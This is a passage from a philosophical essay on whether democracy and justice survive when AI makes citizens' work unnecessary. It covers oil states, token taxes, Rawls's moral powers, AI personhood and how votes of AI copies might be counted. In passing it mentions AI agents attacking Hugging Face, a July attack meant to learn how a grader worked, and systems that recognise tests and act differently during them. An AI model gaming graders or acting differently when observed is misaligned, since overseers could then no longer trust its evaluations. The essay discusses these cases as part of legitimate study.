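Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show the effect of oil, because the two countries already differed in many ways before either found it. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. On this view, many oil-rich dictatorships would have been dictatorships without oil.

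Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil made it harder for countries to become democratic only after governments nationalised the industry and began to keep the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies had taken much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. This explanation fits the theory of leverage well, because oil frees a government from its taxpayers only when the government gets the revenue. By the same logic, AI profits that go to a company abroad would leave a government poorer and still dependent on its people.

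Oil states also show that people can lose leverage without losing their income. In Saudi Arabia, for example, people receive benefits but have little say over who governs them. In *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is doubtful for the two Gulf states, which are fairly rich and spend a good deal on their citizens.

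Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that rulers find it harder to take leverage away from people who already have a vote than to deny it to people who never had one. But Norway still needs teachers, nurses and engineers, and it taxes their wages. Oil replaced some of the government's income but not the work people do, which every oil state, democratic or not, still needs. The AI systems that worry Kulveit and colleagues would replace both the income and the work, and could also do the work of the police, which oil can only pay for.

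### Jobs so far

Whether AI is close to replacing the people a government depends on is partly a question about employment. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the share of American income that goes to workers has barely changed in over a century, but Carvalho cites research that finds it at its lowest since the Great Depression. Economists measure the share in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement. The decline Carvalho describes came before AI was widely used, so it is weak evidence about AI's effects.

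The clearest sign of an effect is among people starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that American employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Irwin and colleagues cite earlier work by Brynjolfsson's group as showing a 16 percent rise in unemployment in such jobs. But the research measures employment in particular occupations, and someone who doesn't get a job as a programmer may find other work.

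The gap among young workers fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies will replace junior workers first. Yet the title of the August update begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and most workers have kept their jobs so far. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations in Denmark to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on anyone's earnings or hours. Its data end in 2024, before companies made much use of AI agents, so they don't show what effect agents will have.

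These figures are only partly reassuring about workers' leverage, which depends on what an employer could do if its staff walked out. An employer may be able to replace its staff long before it does so. A company with a working AI agent for customer support could keep all its human staff and still refuse them a raise, so their bargaining position would worsen while employment still looked healthy. The results of strikes and wage negotiations in exposed occupations would be better evidence of leverage than the number of jobs, and they might show a change sooner.

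### Would democracy outlast its causes?

Defenders of liberal democracy can accept this history and still deny that it predicts anything, because institutions often survive the conditions that produced them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that all 27 countries that one dataset counts as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020, although democracy was interrupted in some of them, as in Germany under the Nazis. Once people can vote, they gain more control over the army. They also build parties, unions and other organisations that would lose their purpose under a dictatorship, which gives them a reason to defend democracy.

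This reply probably explains much of what happened in Norway. But some of the things that protect democracy depend on people being able to refuse to work or fight. A union has less power if its members can't stop production, and voters who control an army through its soldiers may not control one made up of drones. Courts, parties and the habit of holding elections would last longer, perhaps for generations, because they depend less directly on anyone's work.

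Elections can also survive while losing much of their effect. According to the Academy, Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish between the power the law gives people and the power they have in practice. When a reform gives people more legal power, an elite may compensate by investing in its own practical power. After the American Civil War, former slaves in the South gained the vote, but landowners kept the plantations running on cheap labour by restricting workers' movement, taking the vote away again and using violence. Something similar but milder could happen in a country where everyone can vote but a few companies run most of the economy.

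Heavy taxes on the owners of AI could provoke them to attempt a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, argue that democracy gives the rich a motive for a coup because it redistributes more than other regimes, and that it is harder to sustain in very unequal societies. Voters might promise the rich low taxes, but such promises are no more credible than the elite's promises to the poor. Historically, plotters have also needed soldiers who would follow them. A coup would be easier if they needed only the people who control an automated army.

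The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička made the most direct criticism of Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). In their scenario, people mostly look on as they lose their influence, but Jedlička expects them to fight back. He says that collective action and conflict are "largely absent" from such gradual scenarios, which include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that slows it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt but assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it.

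Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He admits that their direct effects were often short-lived. Acemoglu and Robinson give him a stronger argument than his own, because they list both among the disturbances that frightened the elite into passing the Reform Act of 1832. Although the rioters didn't stop the machines, they helped to change the political system. The first people to benefit were mostly better off than the rioters.

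He also mentions hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, in which the union demanded rules on the use of AI. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the weavers were. But he also expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to form a bloc that defends it. The European Union may be able to absorb the shock with less conflict than the United States because it has stronger worker protection and social security.

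But the writers could strike because the studios still needed scripts, and the Luddites faced soldiers who were themselves ordinary people. Resistance works best while people still have leverage. It could come early through what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", an upheaval that people bring about because they expect very powerful AI, possibly before it exists. If people act early enough, the gradual loss of influence may never get very far, but if they wait until they have lost their jobs, they will have more reason to resist and fewer means. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will wait, because the changes could look like progress for a long time, with rising output, less crime and better public services.

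### Taxing tokens

Voters could also use the power they have now to tax AI, so that the state can pay for pensions and schools when fewer people earn wages. Irwin and colleagues report a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of output:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital owners' share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. With ε arbitrarily set to 1, the maximum is 37.5 percent of output if workers earn 60 percent of income. It falls to about 11 percent if they earn only 12 percent, as they might after AI took over four-fifths of the work.

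Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a tax on tokens, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes. Developers already bill many customers by the token. If a customer's tokens cost one dollar and the tax were 10 percent, the developer would owe ten cents to the country where the customer is. A developer couldn't avoid the tax by moving its profits to a tax haven, and countries without AI companies of their own would also collect revenue.

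Taxing computation instead would be easier to check. But a developer that produced the same thousand tokens with half the computation would pay half the tax, even though the tokens replaced just as much human labour.

Enforcement is the main practical problem. A developer could report too few tokens, especially when a model writes long passages of reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies, which own the computers most models run on, check the reported figures against their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model directly. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to do the first two of these reliably. A company that ran a freely available model on its own machines could avoid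 the tax altogether unless the government kept track of the chips. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed its internet companies, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries introduce the tax together.

The tax's design also has a problem. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so as not to discourage investment, and would exempt AI services that one business sells to another. A firm that replaced its bookkeepers with AI agents would then apparently not pay the tax. Irwin and colleagues also argue that current tax systems encourage companies to replace people with machines, because governments tax wages more heavily than capital. Exempting business use would leave much of that incentive in place.

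Even a token tax that worked perfectly would replace the lost revenue but not people's leverage over the government. A government funded by it would resemble one funded by oil. Irwin and colleagues see this danger and want legislatures to act before governments lose their reason to care about their people. Taxing only final consumption might help a little, because the revenue would depend on people being able to buy AI services, so the government would have an interest in keeping them solvent. But if most people's money came from government benefits, the government would mainly be collecting its own money back, and it would have to get the rest of its revenue from the companies that own the AI.

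## Equality and mutual need as conditions of justice

A government that no longer needs its people might still owe them something, but some of the best-known theories of justice start from people who need one another. Social-contract theorists justify rules by asking what terms people would agree to live under. That question only makes sense if everyone has a reason to want an agreement, usually because they can help or hurt one another. AI agents could undermine this assumption by being either too weak to bargain with people or too strong to need to.

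### Hobbes, Hume and Rawls

Hobbes's remark about the strong man who has to sleep is part of a longer argument about equality. The weak can also win by joining forces, and Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in strength, offering the half-joking evidence that everyone is satisfied with his own share of wisdom. Equality at first leads to conflict, because two people who want the same thing both hope to get it, so each fears the other and has a reason to strike first. But since nobody can win for good, everyone does better by accepting common rules. Hobbes added that even if people aren't equal, they must treat one another as equals, because people who think themselves equal won't make peace on any other terms.

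Hobbes also saw that, without equality, power alone could give someone a right to rule. He derived God's right to rule from irresistible power, not from people's gratitude for having been created. He wrote that a man with such power would have had no reason not to rule everybody as he saw fit.

David Hume didn't believe that governments rest on a contract, but he too thought that justice depends on circumstances. In his view, property rules are useful only if goods are moderately scarce and people are neither perfectly generous nor completely ruthless. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they would own things only as long as we let them.

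Hume thought humans actually stand in this position toward animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine they stood in it toward the American Indians too, and had thrown off all restraint in dealing with them. He seems to have thought their mistake was to overrate their own superiority. Most readers today would say that the Europeans would have wronged the Indians even if they had been as superior as they imagined.

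Rawls adopted much of this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) under the name "circumstances of justice", the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary. Under these conditions, people live at the same time in the same territory. They are similar enough in their powers that nobody can dominate the rest, and everyone is vulnerable to attack and to the combined force of others. Resources are scarce enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but not so scarce that it breaks down.

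### If humans are the weaker party

At present, AI agents are mostly the weaker party in their relations with people, as in the inequality Hume described. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, could not prevent an outside process from stopping them.

If AI systems became too capable for people to resist and had no use for human work, then by Hume's reasoning they would owe people gentle treatment but not justice. They could take people's houses whenever they wanted the land. Even gentle treatment would be uncertain. Hume could rely on sympathy because he thought it was part of human nature, but an AI system's concern for others depends on its training and could be absent or greater than most people's.

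If people settled the terms now, while they are still the stronger party, they could not enforce them after AI systems became stronger. An elite's promise to keep paying the poor has the same problem, because nobody can enforce it once the danger has passed. Rawls used the term *modus vivendi* for an arrangement that each side keeps only while it is convenient. An agreement with AI systems that expected to become stronger would be a modus vivendi, unless the systems were committed to fair terms whatever the balance of power. So people have a selfish reason to care whether an AI system can have such a commitment. For Rawls, being able to have it is also one of the two capacities that make someone a person.

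### The two moral powers

Rawls gave separate accounts of when justice is needed and of who is entitled to it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he defined a person, for political purposes, as anyone with two capacities, which he called the moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act because of them rather than merely in line with them. Someone without it couldn't be trusted to keep those terms. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what makes one's life worthwhile. Without this capacity, a person would have nothing to gain from fair terms. Rawls deliberately left souls, consciousness and human nature out of the definition, because free citizens will always disagree about such things.

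The permit agent applies the zoning code and pursues a goal the city gave it, which is to clear the backlog. Unless it can also conclude that this goal isn't worth pursuing, it has no conception of the good in Rawls's sense.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that an AI system could have both of Rawls's moral powers without being sentient, meaning without having any experiences that feel good or bad. Understanding and applying principles are testable skills. Acting *from* justice is a harder case because it seems to require a sincere motive. They reply that Rawls included this requirement to rule out the citizen who obeys the rules only while doing so benefits him. That citizen is a problem because he will break the rules when circumstances change, whatever he feels. A commitment that lasted across a wide range of circumstances would therefore be enough. A researcher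 could test for one by placing the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another. Nobody can run that experiment on a human being, and Kant thought that people can't be certain of their own motives either.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. The July attack, whose main aim was to find out how a grader worked, makes this worry more serious. A system whose legal standing depended on a test of its sincerity would have an even stronger reason to study the test.

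To illustrate the conception of the good, they describe an artist who cares about her work and not at all about her own happiness. Rawls would count her aims as a conception of the good, and he didn't give citizens' claims more weight for being strongly felt. In his theory, the state distributes "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, which help with almost any plan of life. An AI system devoted to science could use income to buy computing power.

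Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject the objection that nothing can be good *for* such a system, just as a spreadsheet is no better off when it shows a profit. They reply that a spreadsheet can't choose or revise its aims, and that it would be paternalistic to tell an agent who can do both that its aims don't really matter to it.

A harder objection is that developers train the aims into the system. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that families and schools shape people too, and that the ability to revise the result is what matters. This is less convincing for a product, because a developer, unlike a parent, can start over until the result has the aims the developer wants. It can try a thousand versions and keep the one that reflects at length on its values but always decides in the company's favour.

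They don't think any present system has either power. Language models are good at moral argument but behave very inconsistently, as the July agents did. The idea that today's systems could pursue a conception of the good as a person does over a lifetime also seems fanciful to them. They expect the moral powers to appear only if developers deliberately build them in.

### Four ways to respond

If somebody did build such a system, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see four possible responses.

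1. *Revise* Rawls's conception of the person by adding a requirement of sentience.
2. *Reject* the conception, and base personhood on some fuller doctrine about what minds or human beings are.
3. *Extend* it, so that artificial persons become citizens on the same terms as everyone else.
4. *Rethink* what persons of such different kinds owe one another, while accepting that artificial persons are persons.

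They think all four may be defensible. They object to *Revise* because Rawls wanted a conception of justice that citizens with different beliefs could share, and sentience is among the most disputed ideas in philosophy. *Reject*, which Lazar himself briefly defended in 2023, means imposing one group's doctrine on people who can reasonably refuse it. *Extend* applies principles made for human lives to beings that live quite differently. They tentatively choose *Rethink*, mainly because artificial persons would disturb every one of Rawls's circumstances of justice.

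| Circumstance of justice | Human persons | Artificial persons |
|---|---|---|
| Living at the same time in one territory | Are in one place at a time, and die | Could run in many places and survive indefinitely |
| Rough equality of power | Can't multiply themselves | Could fork, or split into copies, as often as the available computers allow |
| Vulnerability to others | Fear injury and prison | Have no body to injure, but others could delete them or cut their power |
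| Moderate scarcity | Need food, shelter and one another's work | Need computing power and electricity, and perhaps nobody's work |

Suppose a town divides its electricity equally among 1,000 residents, one of whom is artificial. That resident then forks into 1,000 copies. If the town counts every copy, the copies receive just over half of the electricity, and each human's share falls by half. If it counts them as one resident, each copy gets a millionth of the total. That may be fair on the day of the split. After ten years of different work and different friends, though, the copies would have much the same claim to be separate persons as identical twins do. (Counting votes raises the same difficulty.)

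Indefinite survival also changes bargaining. A party that never dies can outlast its opponents and keep accumulating property without ever passing it on. Backups also weaken Hobbes's argument that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, since destroying an AI system achieves very little if someone can restore it from a copy.

Scarcity would remain, since people and artificial persons would draw on the same power stations. But competition for electricity gives them a reason to cooperate only if neither side can simply take it and each has something the other wants. People have something to withhold as long as they run the power stations and chip factories. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that a god has no need to live in a city. An artificial person might be able to cooperate on fair terms but have no self-interested reason to.

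### Behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls asked which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows what position in society they will occupy. He expected them to choose terms that are acceptable from every position. This requires them to reason about each position, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that people could do this for an artificial person. It may be easier for an AI system to reason about a human's position, because its training on human writing gives it plenty of evidence about what people want and fear.

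A lack of inner life need not exclude artificial persons from Rawls's exercise, which requires people to work out what someone needs, not to imagine how it feels to be them. A sighted legislator, for example, can work out that a blind voter needs a ballot she can read by touch. It is harder to know what an artificial person would count as a loss. If someone deletes a copy an hour after it splits off, it is unclear whether a person has died or has lost an hour's memories. Legislators could ask the system, but its developer might have trained it to give a convenient answer.

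Howells-Whitaker and Lazar draw some hope from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that any principle that depends on facts rests on a deeper one that doesn't. For example, someone might believe that nobody should live at another's mercy, and derive different rules from this for people and for beings that can fork. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't say what the rules would be, and they leave open whether the two kinds of person would share a constitution or deal with each other more as separate nations do.

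### Is there anyone to wrong?

Many philosophers who want people to take the moral status of AI seriously, such as Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, focus mainly on sentience. Their reasoning is that if a system feels nothing, cheating it leaves nobody worse off.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar respond by imagining non-sentient systems that have both moral powers, have kept the rules and have helped to produce a society's wealth. When the systems ask for their share, people refuse, whatever the systems say or do, because nobody can show that they feel anything. The refusal sounds unfair, but the example assumes that somebody is being cheated, which the defender of sentience denies.

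Their argument about thresholds is stronger. Suppose an upgrade gives a system with both powers as much feeling as a shrimp. Under a sentience requirement, it goes from having the status of a chair to being an equal citizen. If the required level is higher, a system with the feelings of a dolphin might still have no claim to citizenship. If standing instead rises with sentience, the result is a caste system in which people with dulled emotions rank below everyone else. The last two points are hard to answer, but a defender of sentience can resist the shrimp example by treating feeling as one of several conditions that must all be met. A small amount of feeling can then change a system's status because it meets the last remaining condition.

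If equal citizenship doesn't require sentience, it is harder to exclude companies. List thinks a well-organised company can respond to moral judgement, and boards often revise their companies' aims. Yet few people want BP to be an equal citizen. One could reply that BP's staff and shareholders are already citizens, so counting BP would count them twice, but this reply is weaker for a company run by AI agents.

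*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, concerns systems that one can reasonably regard either as persons or as falling far short of personhood. People who misjudge such systems might enslave persons or sacrifice human interests for machines. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hope to avoid the dispute over consciousness, but people could disagree just as reasonably about whether a system really acts from a sense of justice. Researchers could at least collect some evidence about whether it does.

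### A line around the species

Fukuyama's Factor X offers another way to exclude machines, by basing rights on what human beings share. Ehrett (2026) describes a religious form of this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*. He writes that the American legal tradition reserved personhood rights such as free speech for human beings because of beliefs about their created nature. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite, Pope Leo XIV holds that AI systems have neither consciousness nor a moral conscience.

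This view has an advantage over Rawls's because it includes every infant and every disabled adult, whatever their abilities. It is weaker as a public justification, because an atheist has no reason to accept a law that rests on creation. In a secular version, people could favour their own species simply because it is theirs. But then a stronger AI system could favour its own kind for the same reason, and people would have no grounds to object.

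*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that societies confer, often to solve practical problems, and avoids the question of what persons really are. This is a sensible way to settle legal questions, such as whether someone can sue a ship. As an account of all moral standing, it would be alarming in the reversed version of Hume's case, because people would have only the standing that the stronger party chose to confer. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject the idea that a society can simply decide whom to respect.

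### Too dangerous to admit

Someone could accept that artificial persons would have claims and still think it too dangerous to recognise them. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles published by the Future of Life Institute, has more than 900 individual signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The signatories oppose legal personhood for AI systems and the design of any system that would deserve it. In a poll of 1,004 likely American voters by the organisers, 80 percent preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI, but this result concerns control, not what an artificial person would be owed.

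The signatories concede that a machine could deserve personhood when they ask developers not to build one that does. Their position is closer to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's than one might expect, since *Artificial Persons* ends with the question of whether anyone should create such beings. The two sides disagree about what to do if someone creates one anyway.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite, as a contrasting view, John P. Nelson's *It's Safer to Give Personhood to Bears than to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which emphasises the hazards of admitting AI agents as persons, whether or not they are sentient. The title's comparison is a good one because a bear with rights can't copy itself, buy a newspaper company or plan a lawsuit.

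In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, the computer scientist Bryson (2026) argues that no artefact can be a human being's peer. If people gave responsibility to something that a company can manufacture and copy quickly, she writes, it would only become a channel for the power of capital. In the electricity example, whoever owns the thousand copies would collect half of the town's supply, even if nobody was malicious and the copies didn't rebel. This is a strong argument against recognising artificial persons who have owners, but it is weaker if they have none.

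*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to reconcile rights with safety. It argues that a system nobody can align with moral norms probably wouldn't qualify as a person, so the law would not stop people from installing an off-switch in it. It also suggests that systems might become more hostile if people denied them a status that others had. Rawls's requirement of a sense of justice would screen out dangerous systems in a similar way, if the examiners made no mistakes. But the systems that passed would raise a different problem. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, warns that trying to control and align AI systems may be ethically untenable if they are persons.

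Beings can still have a claim to justice when honoring it would be dangerous. Thomas Jefferson wrote of American slavery in 1820 that justice was in one scale and self-preservation in the other, which at least admitted that the slaves had justice on their side. AI developers have a much easier choice than the one he claimed to face, because they can still decide not to create beings they would be afraid to free.

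### Justice without mutual need

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think artificial persons would have claims because of their moral powers, even if they were very unlike humans. But Rawls used the circumstances of justice, which include rough equality and mutual need, to explain why anyone would accept what justice demands. If artificial persons didn't need people, or if people had complete power over them, those claims would have to hold without mutual need.

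Severe disability is a good test of whether justice requires equality and mutual need. A man with a profound intellectual disability may never work, bargain or threaten anyone. If his guardian steals his savings, nearly everybody would call the theft unjust, not merely unkind. Yet Hume's reasoning implies that the man owned the money only by our permission.

Rawls included infants among those owed justice because they have the potential to develop the moral powers, but he put off the question of people who will never develop them. Potential is also an awkward basis for rights. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho and Utah, which deny legal personhood to AI, have laws declaring that embryos are people. Some supporters of such laws appeal to what an embryo may become, and one could make the same argument for AI.

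A contract theorist might reply that anyone can suffer a brain injury, so prudent people would agree to protect the disabled as a kind of insurance. This argument gives less support to protecting people disabled from birth, because Rawls's choosers represent cooperating citizens, not them. Martha Nussbaum, a critic of Rawls's treatment of disability, argued that contract theorists confuse who draws up the terms with whom the terms are for. People who can't bargain can still be among those the terms protect. That seems right. Mutual need may explain why people set up courts but not determine whom the courts should protect.

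Rawls thought we owe animals compassion but not justice, because they lack the moral powers. The disabled man may lack them too, so anyone who thinks we owe justice to him but not to pigs has to appeal to something else, such as his species or his relationships with other people. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue instead for giving animals several kinds of political standing. If they are right, the moral powers aren't necessary for being owed justice. They could still be sufficient, in which case an artificial person who had them would be owed justice.

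By the same reasoning, people in the reversed version of Hume's case would keep their claims to justice even if they could neither resist the AI systems nor be useful to them. But others might not honour those claims. The disabled man has relatives, voters and judges who take his side and have the power to help him. Pigs have few such allies, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar remark that pigs benefit little from the fact that nobody really doubts they are sentient. People who had lost their power would need allies among the AI systems, and they couldn't rely on finding any unless the systems had the sense of justice that today's systems lack.

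## Who belongs to the people, and how votes are counted

Someone can be owed justice without having a vote. Courts will side with a six-year-old or a tourist who has been robbed, though neither can vote. A country that agreed it owed justice to an AI system would still have to decide whether the system belonged to the demos. Democratic theorists have never agreed on how to decide this even for human beings.

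### The boundary problem

A democracy can't settle by vote who may vote, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. Theorists call this the boundary problem. In 1959, for example, Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted by about two to one in favour. The second result was fairer, but the men had no better claim than the women to decide the question either time.

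The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that every people could decide for itself who belonged to it. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that a dictator's party could then call its rule a democracy by declaring that only party members were the people. He and others looked for a principle that would determine who belonged to the people, whatever the existing voters thought.

- The *all-affected principle* gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects.
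- The *all-subjected principle* gives a say to everyone who has to obey the decision.
- *Dahl's criterion of inclusion*, from his 1989 book *Democracy and Its Critics*, gives full membership to all adults who are subject to the laws, except those who are only passing through or are demonstrably incapable of taking part.

### Could an AI agent qualify?

Suppose the council votes on whether to stop using the permit agent. Whether this affects the agent's interests depends on what an interest is. The philosopher John Basl holds that anything organised toward ends has a kind of interest in reaching them, as a plant has in getting water. In that sense the agent has an interest in clearing the backlog, and the all-affected principle would give a say to the agent and to any plant or mould that the decision affected.

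In 2022 the political theorists Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argued that such cases show the principles are incomplete. In their view, a member of the demos must both stand in the right relation to a decision and be the right kind of entity. They distinguish a political patient, whose interests deserve political concern for its own sake, from a political agent, which can act politically or make political judgements.

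One possible test for being a patient is autonomy, the ability to set one's own aims and pursue them. Kim Angell counts only people's interest in leading an autonomous life. This fits existing electoral law quite well, since it leaves out young children. But Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg object that it also implies politicians needn't consider children's interests at all. They prefer consciousness as the test, which children and many animals pass, but the permit agent passes only if it has experiences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who think a system could be a person without feeling anything, point out that feeling less than people do is not why chimpanzees are denied the vote. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg can accept this, because they think voters must be agents as well as patients.

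The all-subjected principle gives a vote to those bound by the law. An agent does not qualify even if it applies the zoning code all day, because the code binds the city and the agent has no legal duties of its own. A legislature could give the agent duties by making it a legal person, as New Zealand did for a river. If legal personhood were enough, both the agent and the river could vote. The existing voters' representatives would also decide who became a legal person, so the boundary problem would return.

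On a stricter reading, the law subjects only those who can follow it and recognise its authority. Following it is already difficult for AI systems. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg cite a study of self-driving cars which found that even Dutch traffic law was full of vague terms and conflicting rules. Language models probably handle vagueness better than the systems of that time, so this obstacle looks smaller now.

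Recognising authority is harder. Most people reliably avoid both murder and jumping off tall buildings, but only in avoiding murder might they be obeying an authority they consider legitimate. An agent that follows the zoning code only because violations lead to appeals treats the law as a hazard to avoid, like a fall from a building. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg are unsure that AI will ever do more than this, because judging whether an authority is legitimate takes moral reasoning, much like the sense of justice that Rawls expected of persons.

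An AI system that suffered but couldn't make political judgements might qualify under the all-affected principle, and one that judged well but felt nothing might qualify under the all-subjected principle. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg suggest that each principle should require a member to be both an agent and a patient. The first is meant to give affected people control, which only agents can exercise. The second is meant to protect the freedom of people who must obey, and only patients have an interest in freedom. There is no good evidence that any AI system today is both an agent and a patient.

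Dahl's criterion rests on the presumption that adults are the best judges of their own interests unless someone shows otherwise. People learned this from long experience of some adults deciding for others. They have no comparable experience with AI systems, and a developer can choose what its system will regard as the system's own interests. Dahl's exceptions for children and transients are also awkward to apply, since an AI system has no obvious age of majority and a copy that runs for only an hour would count as a transient.

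### What makes people countable

Even if a future AI system met all these conditions, an election official would still need to know how many voters to count it as. "One person, one vote" works because people are separate, live a long time, and take a lot of time and resources to produce.

A person has one body and appears once on the electoral roll. An AI system might run as fifty copies that share a memory, or as one program that holds fifty conversations, and it isn't obvious whether either would count as one voter or fifty.

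People also normally live under the laws they vote for and can change their minds at the next election. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes could conceivably be sentient, but doubt it could be a person, because the moral powers become evident over a whole life. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect economic pressure to make such short lives common. An owner could delete an outdated mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware. Much of an electorate could then be replaced between the start of a campaign and polling day.

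Children take about eighteen years to reach voting age and may not vote as their parents hoped, so having them is not a practical way for a party to win the next election. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) described a problem that could arise without this delay, which he called the "Copy or Vote Paradox". He imagined a machine that claims to be self-aware, which nobody can disprove. The machine cites a 1942 Supreme Court decision that calls procreation a basic civil right, and copying itself is the only way it can procreate. Its copies first want to count toward representation in Congress, and later they want to vote. Calo asked whether the state should take away the right to copy or the right to vote. He didn't expect such machines in the foreseeable future, but thought scholars who discussed them were overlooking problems of this kind.

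### Fifty copies at the polls

Suppose 1,000 people in a town vote on a proposal and defeat it by 520 to 480. The town then admits one AI system to the demos, and the system runs 50 copies that all support the proposal. If each copy has a vote, the proposal passes by 530 to 520. If the system has one vote, the proposal fails by 520 to 481. The people vote the same way in both cases, so the result depends on whether the town gives a vote to each copy or one vote to the whole system.

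If the copies vote with the minority, that side wins whenever the copies outnumber the majority's lead among people, so 41 copies would have been enough here. In a country where 30 million people vote and the sides are one percentage point apart, it would take just over 300,000 copies. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents for a single test in July 2026, so a large company might be able to run 300,000.

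Fifty immigrants who agreed with the minority would also change the result, and that would be no reason to deny them the vote. But neither side can bring in fifty more immigrants after seeing the opinion polls. If copies of an AI system could vote, a side losing by 520 to 530 could buy 11 copies and win by 531 to 530. The other side could then buy more, and the result would eventually depend on which side could afford more copies.

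The town could count the system in other ways. In the table, ten copies run on each machine. The computing-power rule gives each machine one vote, and the fixed-bloc rule gives all AI systems together 20 votes.

| Who or what gets a vote | For | Against | How to gain influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy | 530 | 520 | Run more copies |
| Each model | 481 | 520 | Alter the model slightly and register it as a new one |
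| Each owner | 481 | 520 | Divide the copies among several companies |
| Each machine (computing power) | 485 | 520 | Buy more machines |
| All AI systems, as a fixed bloc | 500 | 520 | Run enough copies to outvote the rest of the bloc |

Counting by model treats all copies of a model as one mind. The attack on Hugging Face gives this some support, since most of the agents were copies of one model and behaved much alike. But at least one agent refused, and if it was one of those copies, it would have had no vote of its own.

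Counting AI systems by owner gives extra votes to people who already have one. Until 1948, British voters with business premises could vote both there and where they lived, and firms in the City of London still appoint voters for local elections, with the number depending on how many people work for them. If the owner decides how to use the extra vote, the AI system hasn't joined the demos.

An advantage of counting votes by computing power is that splitting a system into more copies on the same machines gains no extra votes. But anyone with enough money could buy votes by buying hardware. Prussia had a comparable system until 1918, which sorted voters into three classes by the taxes they paid. The few rich men in the top class chose as many electors as the many poorer men in the bottom class.

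A fixed bloc limits how much copying AI systems affects human voters, although 20 votes could still decide any election in which the human margin was smaller than 20. The bloc also becomes less fair to the systems as their number grows. If a million of them shared 20 votes, each would have a fifty-thousandth of a vote. New Zealand similarly created four Māori seats in 1867 and kept the number at four for more than a century, whatever the size of the Māori population.

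Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Fifty copies sharing one vote would each have a fiftieth of it, and making more would add no votes. Shulman and Bostrom think people would adopt a rule like this if humans could duplicate themselves. But treating copies as one voter gets less fair as the copies become more different, so a state could let each copy claim a full vote after eighteen years of separate life. Making copies would then not help a party win the next election, though a rich and patient party could still make them to win a later one.

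### Deciding who gets made

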